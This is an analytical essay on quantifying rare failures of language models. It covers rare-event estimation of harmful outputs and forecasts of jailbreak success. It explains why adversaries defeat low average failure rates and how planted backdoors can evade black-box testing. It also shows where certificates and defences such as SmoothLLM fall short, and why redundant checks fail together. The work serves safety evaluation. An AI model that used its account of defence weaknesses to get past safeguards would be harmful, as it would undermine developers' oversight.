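Quadratic logit decomposition benefited from the heavier penalty for underestimates because it usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens. For a safety decision, an overestimate is usually less harmful, because it may delay a release, while an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But a developer could also get a conservative estimate by multiplying a less biased one by a safety factor. This factor might have to be large for splitting, because splitting's errors varied more from token to token than those of quadratic logit decomposition.

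The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this error was small compared with the errors of the methods, whose standard deviation across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten.

### Whole responses to one prompt

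Most harmful behaviour takes more than one token to produce. Models in everyday use choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a safe response one time and a harmful one the next. A tester can keep the prompt fixed and ask how often it leads to a failure.

The probability of one exact response can be calculated without estimation by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the previous ones. For example, a particular response of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10^-40, which is smaller than 2^-128. But a harmful answer can take too many forms for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.

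*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation to this problem. The original model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the procedure sorts the unfinished responses into groups that seem similarly likely to end in failure. It then copies responses in small groups and removes some from large ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

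Suppose 1,000 unfinished stories each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them have taken a disturbing turn. The procedure could copy these ten until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and reduce the other 990 to 500. If 25 of the disturbing stories and none of the others end up toxic, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. Without copying, the ten disturbing stories would have produced an average of 0.5 toxic stories. Copying improves the estimate less than 500 independent disturbing stories would, because the copies all descend from the same ten beginnings.

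Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the procedure groups responses, though poor grouping makes it more variable. For early checkpoints, they grouped responses by the model's internal activations, since the first few words of a story rarely reveal how it will end. For later checkpoints, they used the score from the classifier that labels the finished story as toxic or not.

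One test of the method used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, 13 of 1,048,576 directly sampled stories were toxic, a rate of 1.24 × 10^-5. The weighted ensemble used 14,336 samples per run, and the estimates from its best versions averaged 1.25 × 10^-5 and 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 runs. This agreement is partly luck, because a rate based on only 13 toxic stories has a standard error of about 28%.

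Individual runs were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 × 10^-5, larger than the probability itself. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10^-5, so the best version was equivalent to about 2.2 times as many direct samples. Grouping by the classifier's score alone and grouping at random both did worse than direct sampling, with efficiencies of 0.38 and 0.18.

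They also tested larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful requests, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table compares the results with those from 10,000 direct samples. The last column is the standard deviation expected from 1,024 direct samples.

| Type of request | Direct reference | Weighted ensemble, mean ± standard deviation | Standard deviation of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
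| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 0.16% |

The method shows an advantage over direct sampling only for the rarest of these failures, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well. Failure rates of a few percent are also easy to measure directly, so this experiment provides little evidence of how the method would perform on rare failures of a large model.

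The weighted ensemble's samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the samples, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Using the old samples, the activation-based versions of the ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the reference on average. Two methods that steer the model toward the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples rarely included stories that counted as failures only under the lower threshold.

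One of these two comes from Rico Angell and colleagues (2026). As Parulekar and Liu describe it, they alter a model's activations to make it less safe, sample responses from the altered model, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give such responses. Parulekar and Liu report that this takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. In the test by Liu and colleagues with the 1.24 × 10^-5 reference, the same method had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, worse than the 2.9 × 10^-5 expected from direct sampling. That test used only one story opening, so it doesn't show which result is more typical. Jake Dorman and colleagues (2026) instead use a random walk through complete responses that favours the rare behaviour, which requires the model to generate full responses repeatedly.

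All these experiments with whole responses use a program to label failures, so the program's false alarms can distort the estimates just as they distort ordinary test results.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A developer also needs to know what will happen when people send untested prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both produced a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of 10^-3 and 10^-9, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

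They forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts from the highest values in a small one. To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = -ln(-ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type. In that case, far enough into the tail,

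ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the worst score to expect among n prompts, ψ = -(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose this probability is about 10^-6 for the worst of 100 prompts and about 10^-4 for the worst of 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If this continues, the probability will be about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

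To test these forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer to each prompt directly from the token probabilities. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data.

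The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and with 900 prompts and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The total risk depends on all the prompts people send, not just the worst one. If people send 100,000 different prompts, each with an elicitation probability of 10^-5, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test prompts.

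Calculating the probability of one specific answer misses other answers that give the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling this way takes a lot of compute, and a prompt with an elicitation probability of 10^-6 will usually produce no harmful responses in 100 samples, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

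The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break this assumption. A dangerous type of prompt that is missing from the test set would also have no effect on the ten highest scores.

### Checking an estimate without the true answer

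A developer cannot compare an estimate with the true probability when the failure is too rare to sample. The table lists what each method relies on, a check that would still be possible, and the smallest probability at which researchers have compared the method with direct sampling.

| Method | Relies on | Possible check | Smallest probability compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on inputs | The search finding the main kinds of failing input | Repeat the search with different starting points and methods | 10^-9 |
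| Quadratic logit decomposition | Independence of the two parts | Try other ways of splitting the activations | 10^-9 |
| Splitting on activations | The fitted distribution of activations | Change the fitted distribution and see how far the estimate moves | 10^-9 |
| Weighted ensemble | Enough runs and informative groups | Compare repeated runs | 1.24 × 10^-5 |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | A regular tail and unchanged prompts | Forecast a larger set of prompts kept aside for the purpose | About 10^-5 (one prompt in 90,000) |

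A developer could also test each method on events common enough to measure by direct sampling, but its accuracy may not carry over to rarer ones. Quadratic logit decomposition's overestimates, for example, grew as the tokens became rarer. Repeated runs reveal random variation, but they can agree closely on a wrong answer if they all depend on the same wrong assumption. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be better evidence that an estimate is accurate.

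One advantage of importance sampling is that the developer can confirm any failure it finds by running the model on the failing input. If that input has a probability of 10^-12 under the chosen distribution, the failure probability p must be at least 10^-12. No similar check can establish that p is small, because the search may always have missed some failing inputs.

An unbiased method can still badly underestimate a small failure probability p. Suppose a method returns zero in 999 of 1,000 runs and 1,000 × p in the other. Its average is exactly p, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly see zero. In general, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 10% chance of being at least ten times too high, but being unbiased does not limit the chance that it is ten times too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety. The rule of three, by contrast, gives an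 upper bound on p with a known chance of being wrong, provided its conditions hold. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety.

The smallest probability in the table, 10^-9, is about 2^-30, which is about 3 × 10^29 times larger than 2^-128. Splitting would need only 39 stages with probability 0.1 each to go below 2^-128. But if the estimate for every stage were 20% too low, the final estimate would be too low by a factor of about 6,000, and no one could check it by direct sampling. Quadratic logit decomposition would need about 2^64 runs to reach 2^-128 even in its best case, which would take 20 million years at 2.5 billion runs a day.

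The designers of ML-KEM chose the distribution of their random errors, but researchers who study a trained model have to fit a distribution to data, and their estimate depends heavily on the tail, where they have no data. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the average by 13 standard deviations is about 2^-127. Under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it is about one in 40 million.

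## Does a low average failure rate hold against an attacker?

Testing and rare-event estimation treat a model's inputs as random draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker chooses the inputs. If a model fails on one in a billion ordinary prompts, an attacker who finds one of the failing prompts can send it a thousand times and get a thousand failures, without changing the average failure rate on ordinary prompts.

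### Where the randomness is

A model's failure probability p is an average over random inputs, so it no longer applies once an attacker picks the input. A cryptographic bound still applies whatever the attacker chooses, because its probability is over the random choice of the defender's secret key and it holds for every attacker whose resources stay within a set limit.

A cipher also has an input that defeats it, the correct key, but an attacker has no information about which of the 2^128 possible keys it is. A model's failing inputs don't depend on a randomly chosen secret and are the same for every user. An attacker can spend months looking for them, and once one person finds one, anyone can use it until the developer changes the model.

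Developers can keep a model's weights (its learned internal numbers) secret, but they are a poor substitute for a secret key. Training produces the weights, so nobody can calculate the chance that an attacker who doesn't know them will find a failing input, and each answer may reveal something about where the model's failures are. Replacing a leaked key is also much easier than retraining a model. Some chatbots choose the words of each answer partly at random, but this offers little protection because an attacker can try again.

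The effect on a whole service depends on how common attackers are. If a share w of all inputs comes from attackers who succeed with probability a, the overall failure rate is

(1 - w) × p + w × a.

Suppose a model's failure rate on ordinary inputs, p, is 10^-9, one input in a million comes from an attacker, and 1% of attacks succeed, which is well within the range testers measure for current models. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10^-8, and attackers cause about 91% of the failures. Reducing p to 2^-128 would prevent only the other 9% of failures.

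### How close the nearest failure is

For image classifiers, researchers can calculate how a low failure rate on random inputs limits the distance to the nearest failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered pictures with random noise added to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Distance here means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in colour values. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then gives, for μ below one half,

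median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure ≤ -σ × Φ^-1(μ).

A fraction μ of the area under a standard bell curve lies to the left of Φ^-1(μ). For μ = 1%, this point is -2.33, so half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a picture the classifier gets wrong.

For a given failure rate, the nearest failure is as far as possible from the original picture when all the failures lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can then cause a failure, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. If 1% of noisy pictures fail, the boundary is 2.33σ from the original picture. The noise as a whole is much longer, about σ × √d for a picture with d colour values, because it spreads over d directions and all but one of them run parallel to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the boundary,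 so a change just over 2.33σ long is enough to cause a failure.

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values. The table uses σ = 0.1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the distance as an equal change to every colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Failure rate in noise (μ) | Nearest failure, at most | With σ = 0.1 | Change per colour value |
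|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3σ | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10^-6 | 4.8σ | 0.48 | 2 |
| 10^-9 | 6.0σ | 0.60 | 3 |
| 2^-128 | 13.1σ | 1.31 | 6 |
| Typical noise, for comparison | 55.4σ | 5.54 | 26 |

Reducing the failure rate μ from 1% to 2^-128 raises the limit only from 2.3σ to 13.1σ. The attacker's change could still be less than a quarter as long as the random noise that the classifier handles almost perfectly. For small μ, the limit is slightly below σ × √(2 ln(1/μ)), which grows very slowly as μ falls. μ would have to fall to about 10^-669 before the limit reached the length of the noise.

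The theorem applies to noisy copies. For the clean picture, the formula gives the exact distance only if the classifier's boundary is flat, which is not true of neural networks. Ford and colleagues therefore compared several networks with the flat-boundary prediction at a 1% failure rate, and found that the distances for most test pictures were close to it. The classifier with adversarial training differed most, and its failures were farther from the clean pictures than predicted. A similarly trained classifier for handwritten digits was also an exception, because it resisted small changes better but made no fewer errors in noise.

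In one case, a classifier mistook a panda picture with added noise of length 31 for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The flat-boundary formula predicted the same mistake at a distance of 0.246, and an automated search found it at 0.189. When any wrong label counted as a failure, the search found one at 0.024, less than a thousandth of the length of the noise.

Nobody has trained a classifier with a failure rate near 2^-128 in noise like this. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images that reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on new ones with the same noise.

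The calculation is only an analogy for chatbots, because text has no equivalent of adding a little noise to every colour value. Proving a similar bound requires precise knowledge of the input distribution, and Ford and colleagues note that earlier results of this kind mostly cover artificial distributions. The calculation still shows that a tiny average failure rate can coexist with failures very close to ordinary inputs.

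An attacker may also be able to create a failure during training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can plant a flaw that no efficient black-box test will find. A customer therefore can't rule out such a flaw by testing a model from an untrusted supplier, however many inputs they can feasibly try. The result is not evidence that ordinary training produces such flaws, because it concerns only flaws planted on purpose.

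### Guaranteeing a prediction with noise

Researchers turned to mathematical guarantees partly because so many defences that had done well in their designers' tests later failed. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes how Carlini and three colleagues selected 13 recent defences for image classifiers and broke all of them, although most of the designers had seriously tried to break their own defence first. By 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defences (Carlini, 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*). In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this record with that of AES, which he called "basically perfect" after a similar number of years. The result that surprised him most was a mathematical guarantee, known as certified robustness, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

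Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version of this guarantee. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer for a picture with its most common answer over many noisy copies. To certify a picture, the procedure takes these steps:

1. It runs the classifier on 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label.
2. It runs the classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how often that label appears.
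3. From this count, it calculates a lower bound pA on the label's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If pA is above one half, it returns the label and a certified radius. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ^-1(pA) - Φ^-1(pB)),

where pB is an upper bound on the share of any other label. Setting pB to 1 - pA simplifies this to R = σ × Φ^-1(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 99%, the radius is 1.16. No change shorter than that can alter the smoothed classifier's most common label.

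The proof uses the same flat boundary as before. A classifier with a flat boundary is the easiest to fool among all those that give a label to at least a share pA of the noisy copies, and even there an attacker has to move the picture by R to bring the label's share down to one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

In smoothing, the defender draws the random noise. The 0.1% is a probability over that noise, so it holds for whatever picture the attacker submits. But it applies to each certificate separately, so among a million certificates, up to 1,000 could be wrong on average.

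The certificates cover only some of the pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures at several radii:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Even at half that length, the smoothed classifier gave no correct, certified answer for 51% of the pictures, a rate of about 2^-1.

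The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, by the same statistics as the rule of three. If all n copies get the same label, the highest possible lower bound is pA = α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α = 0.1% and n = 100,000, pA is 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. Certifying one ImageNet picture with that many copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, raising the limit to 5σ would take more than seven hours per picture, and 6σ would take about 89 days. A limit of 13σ would need roughly 10^39 copies.

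*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the chance requires many more samples. But lowering α to 2^-128 with the same 100,000 copies reduces the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 3.1σ. Keeping it at 3.8σ would take about 13 times as many copies. The amount of computation is a stronger objection, since smoothing already needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture.

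*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. If no label's score can change by more than K times the length of a change to the input, and the top score leads the next one by m, then the label can't change within a distance of m/(2K). The calculation uses no random noise, so there is no α, but the network's design and training have to keep K small. The paper extends this approach to models with a billion parameters, so size alone no longer rules out a certificate against small changes to a picture.

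### Certificates for text

Language models are harder to smooth than image classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the technique was designed for classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels. A chatbot can phrase the same refusal in thousands of ways, so someone first has to decide which answers count as the same. On the input side, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, for which Gaussian noise has no clear meaning.

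SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate depends on the assumption that an attack prompt stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that the assumption rarely holds in practice. Attack success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero.

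The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on this assumption. In a majority vote among 11 copies, the attacker wins about 0.03% of the time if the random changes disable the attack in 90% of copies, but about 25% of the time if they disable it in only 60%. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the strict assumption with success curves fitted to measured attacks. The resulting certificate is more realistic, but it depends on new attacks behaving like the ones already measured. Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption, because their theorem covers every change shorter than R.

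### Checking every input in a set

In exact verification, a program called a verifier receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, and it uses no random sampling.

A very small network shows how this works. Let x1 and x2 be inputs between 0 and 1, and let the network calculate

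y = max(0, x1 - x2) + max(0, x2 - x1).

The verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives only y ≤ 2, which is too loose. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second term is zero, and if x2 is larger, the first term is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

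Each neuron can be on or off, so a verifier may have to check up to 2^n cases for a network with n neurons. Good verifiers skip most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds, but the worst case is still infeasible for large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still describe verification as an open problem. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one. The problems in each set had a combined time limit of at most six hours, on a rented machine with one graphics card or 64 processor cores. The networks included ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft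 collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Some tools attempted problems on VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but a tool could run out of time on any problem before reaching an answer.

A correct proof reduces the failure probability to zero for every input in the set, which is lower than the negligible probabilities that cryptography accepts. The verifier itself can still contain an error. The organisers of a competition between verifiers awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and they didn't generally know the right answers in advance. One team added a statistical method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it faces some of the same limits as testing.

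### Proofs based on how a model works

Exact verification usually covers small regions around particular inputs. Compact proofs instead bound a model's average failure rate over a whole distribution. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and a researcher's explanation of how the model works, and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the model's performance. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation or a tighter bound.

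Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Each one-layer model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one.

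They found that the models solve the task by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying the number with the most weight. Each step up in value multiplies the weight by about 3.4. They also proved that, for this type of model, checking related sequences with at most three different numbers is enough to show that the model handles a sequence correctly. This shortcut greatly reduces the work, but the proof has to count a sequence as a failure whenever the shortcut can't confirm that the model handles it correctly.

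| Proof | Calculations | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 0.08% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2^25 | 4.7% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 29.8% |
| Use a cruder approximation | 2^21 | 99.9997% |

The figures are averages over the 151 models. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less work than checking everything, but the proved limit on the failure rate is nearly 60 times the true rate. Checking every input is impossible for a chatbot, because the 48,262-token vocabulary that Wu and Hilton used allows about 10^468 different prompts of only 100 tokens.

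The limits become loose because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained parts of a real network may largely cancel out, but unless researchers can prove this, they have to assume that the parts all combine in the most harmful way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how these errors build up from layer to layer:

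error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error.

Here K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1. The upper bound on the total error is then 1.5 after four layers, about 102 after ten and about 105,000 after twenty, even if the actual error stays small.

That paper tries to avoid having a person write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a separate trained network that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler features. Training a crosscoder for a story-writing model of 33 million parameters took less than three hours on one graphics card. The researchers obtained informative limits for individual parts of the model but not for the whole model. They reduced the interactions between features, which cause part of the error, by changing how the crosscoder was trained. They hope better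 ways of splitting up the calculation will eventually produce a useful limit for a complete model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the narrower goal of using automated solvers to check statements about small circuits, the parts of a transformer that perform a particular task. One such statement is that a circuit makes the same decision as a simple reference program on every input in a stated set. Circuits extracted from trained models proved too difficult to verify, so the researchers built others that they could verify. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) confirms that compact proofs and verified circuits still work only on small models.

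### What the certificates cover

| Method | What it guarantees | Model in the example | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Same label for all changes shorter than R, with a 0.1% chance of error | ImageNet classifier | 110 seconds per picture |
| Exact verification | A stated property for every input in a set | Networks from 300 neurons upwards | Up to six hours per set of problems |
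| Compact proof | A limit on the average failure rate | One-layer transformer | 2^25 calculations |

A compact proof protects against an attacker only if the limit it proves on the failure rate is zero. If the model may fail on 4.7% of inputs, an attacker can choose one of them. Smoothing and exact verification do cover inputs chosen by an attacker, but in practice mostly when those inputs are small changes to a given starting point.

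*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One reason is that a smoothing certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input, even if that answer is wrong. If an attacker writes a jailbreak prompt from scratch and the model complies, a certificate around that prompt would only guarantee that the model also complies with slight variations of it.

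Small changes are a reasonable test for pictures because they rarely alter what a picture shows. Even there, the allowed change can't be very large. Carlini describes a defence for handwritten digits whose designers claimed more than 60% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so with ten digits no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time.

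The number of words changed in a prompt is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Adding "not" to "delete the backups" changes one word and reverses the instruction. Translating a harmful request into another language changes almost every word, but the model should still refuse. A certificate for all prompts within five words of a known harmful one would not cover the translation, and would include some prompts the model ought to answer. To cover all harmful requests, a verifier would need a definition of the whole set, including wordings nobody has thought of yet. If developers had a program that could reliably recognise those requests, they could also use it to block them directly.

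## Can unreliable models be combined into a reliable system?

Cryptographers routinely make an unreliable test extremely reliable by repeating it. Encryption methods such as RSA need large prime numbers, which a computer finds by testing random numbers. One round of the usual test, Miller-Rabin, can miss a non-prime up to a quarter of the time, but 64 rounds reduce the chance of a miss to at most 2^-128. Repetition helps much less with models, because they tend to make errors on the same inputs.

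### Repeated tests for prime numbers

To test whether an odd number n is prime, the computer writes n - 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number a between 2 and n - 2 and finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n. It then squares that remainder up to s - 1 times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. If n is prime, the list of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n - 1. If n is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers, most choices of a give a list that does neither.

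For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 220 is 2^2 × 55. With a = 2, the list is 128, 30, which proves that 221 is not prime. With a = 21, the list is 200, 220, so 221 passes. 221 passes for only 4 of the 218 possible values of a.

Mathematicians have proved that no composite number passes for more than a quarter of the possible values. With a fresh random a in each round, a composite number therefore passes k rounds with probability at most

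(1/4)^k,

which is 2^-128 for k = 64.

The bound holds for every composite number, even one an attacker chose, because the computer picks its random values afterwards. If a program always used the same 64 published values, an attacker could construct a composite number that passes all 64 rounds, and repeating the rounds would give the same result.

### The same arithmetic for models

Suppose 20 models each check an answer, and a harmful answer gets through only if all of them miss it. If each model misses 1% of harmful answers and the misses are independent, the probability that all 20 miss a given harmful answer is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, which is less than 2^-128.

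Suppose one harmful answer in 10,000 gets past every model. This is a common-cause failure, in which one input or flaw makes several components fail at once. The table shows its effect if each model still misses 1% of harmful answers overall.

| Checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 1 in 10,000 defeating every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |
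| 20 | 10^-40 | 1.00 × 10^-4 |

The third check halves the failure probability, and the next 17 together reduce it by about 1%.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar limit, even if each answer uses fresh random numbers. Let m(x) be the chance that the model misses the problem in input x. It misses n times in a row with probability m(x)^n, so the overall failure probability is

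average of m(x)^n, with x drawn at random from D.

Let m(x) be the probability that a single run gives the wrong answer on input x. For the Miller-Rabin primality test, m(x) is at most 1/4 for every composite number, but nobody has proved such a limit for a chatbot. If m(x) is 1 for some input, every run fails on that input, so repetition doesn't help, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

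Extra checks also cause false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, together they reject about 18%. Miller-Rabin avoids this problem because it never rejects a prime.

### Majority votes

A system can also take the answer that most models give. If three independent voters are each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

3e^2 - 2e^3.

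An error rate of 1% per voter becomes about 0.03%. Getting below 2^-128 would take 53 such voters.

When there are two possible answers, voting helps only if each voter is right more than half the time. If 101 independent voters are each wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, but if they are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. So if an attacker finds an input that fools a model 60% of the time, a vote among copies of that model would help the attacker.

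### Separately written programs

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. The cost of writing the same program several times limited its use, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again.

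The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is from the 1980s. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

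Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

By their counts, the average program failed on about 702 inputs per million. In a group of three chosen at random, at least two would have failed on about 37, so a majority vote would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million.

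About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also puts them on a line. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several mistakes that also appeared in other programs.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs. Defenders of N-version programming argued that a stricter development process could keep the versions independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why separate development may not be enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard and another program is more likely to fail on it too.

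Let m(x) now be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail with probability

average of m(x)^2 = (average of m(x))^2 + variance of m(x).

If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the usual multiplication is correct. With an average failure rate of 0.1%, two programs would then fail together on one input in a million. But suppose all the failures come from 0.2% of inputs, and half of all programs fail on each of those. The average is still 0.1%, but two programs fail together on 500 inputs in a million. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

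Some systems use a second program to detect errors instead of outvoting them. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This approach works when the system can stop safely, but it can't detect an error if both programs give the same wrong answer.

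### Why testing can't establish independence

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why engineers can't confirm by experiment that failures in very reliable systems are independent and then multiply the failure rates. They consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, a majority vote fails with a probability of about 10^-8 per hour. Without that assumption, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

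In another example, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^-7 per hour, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the three-program system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

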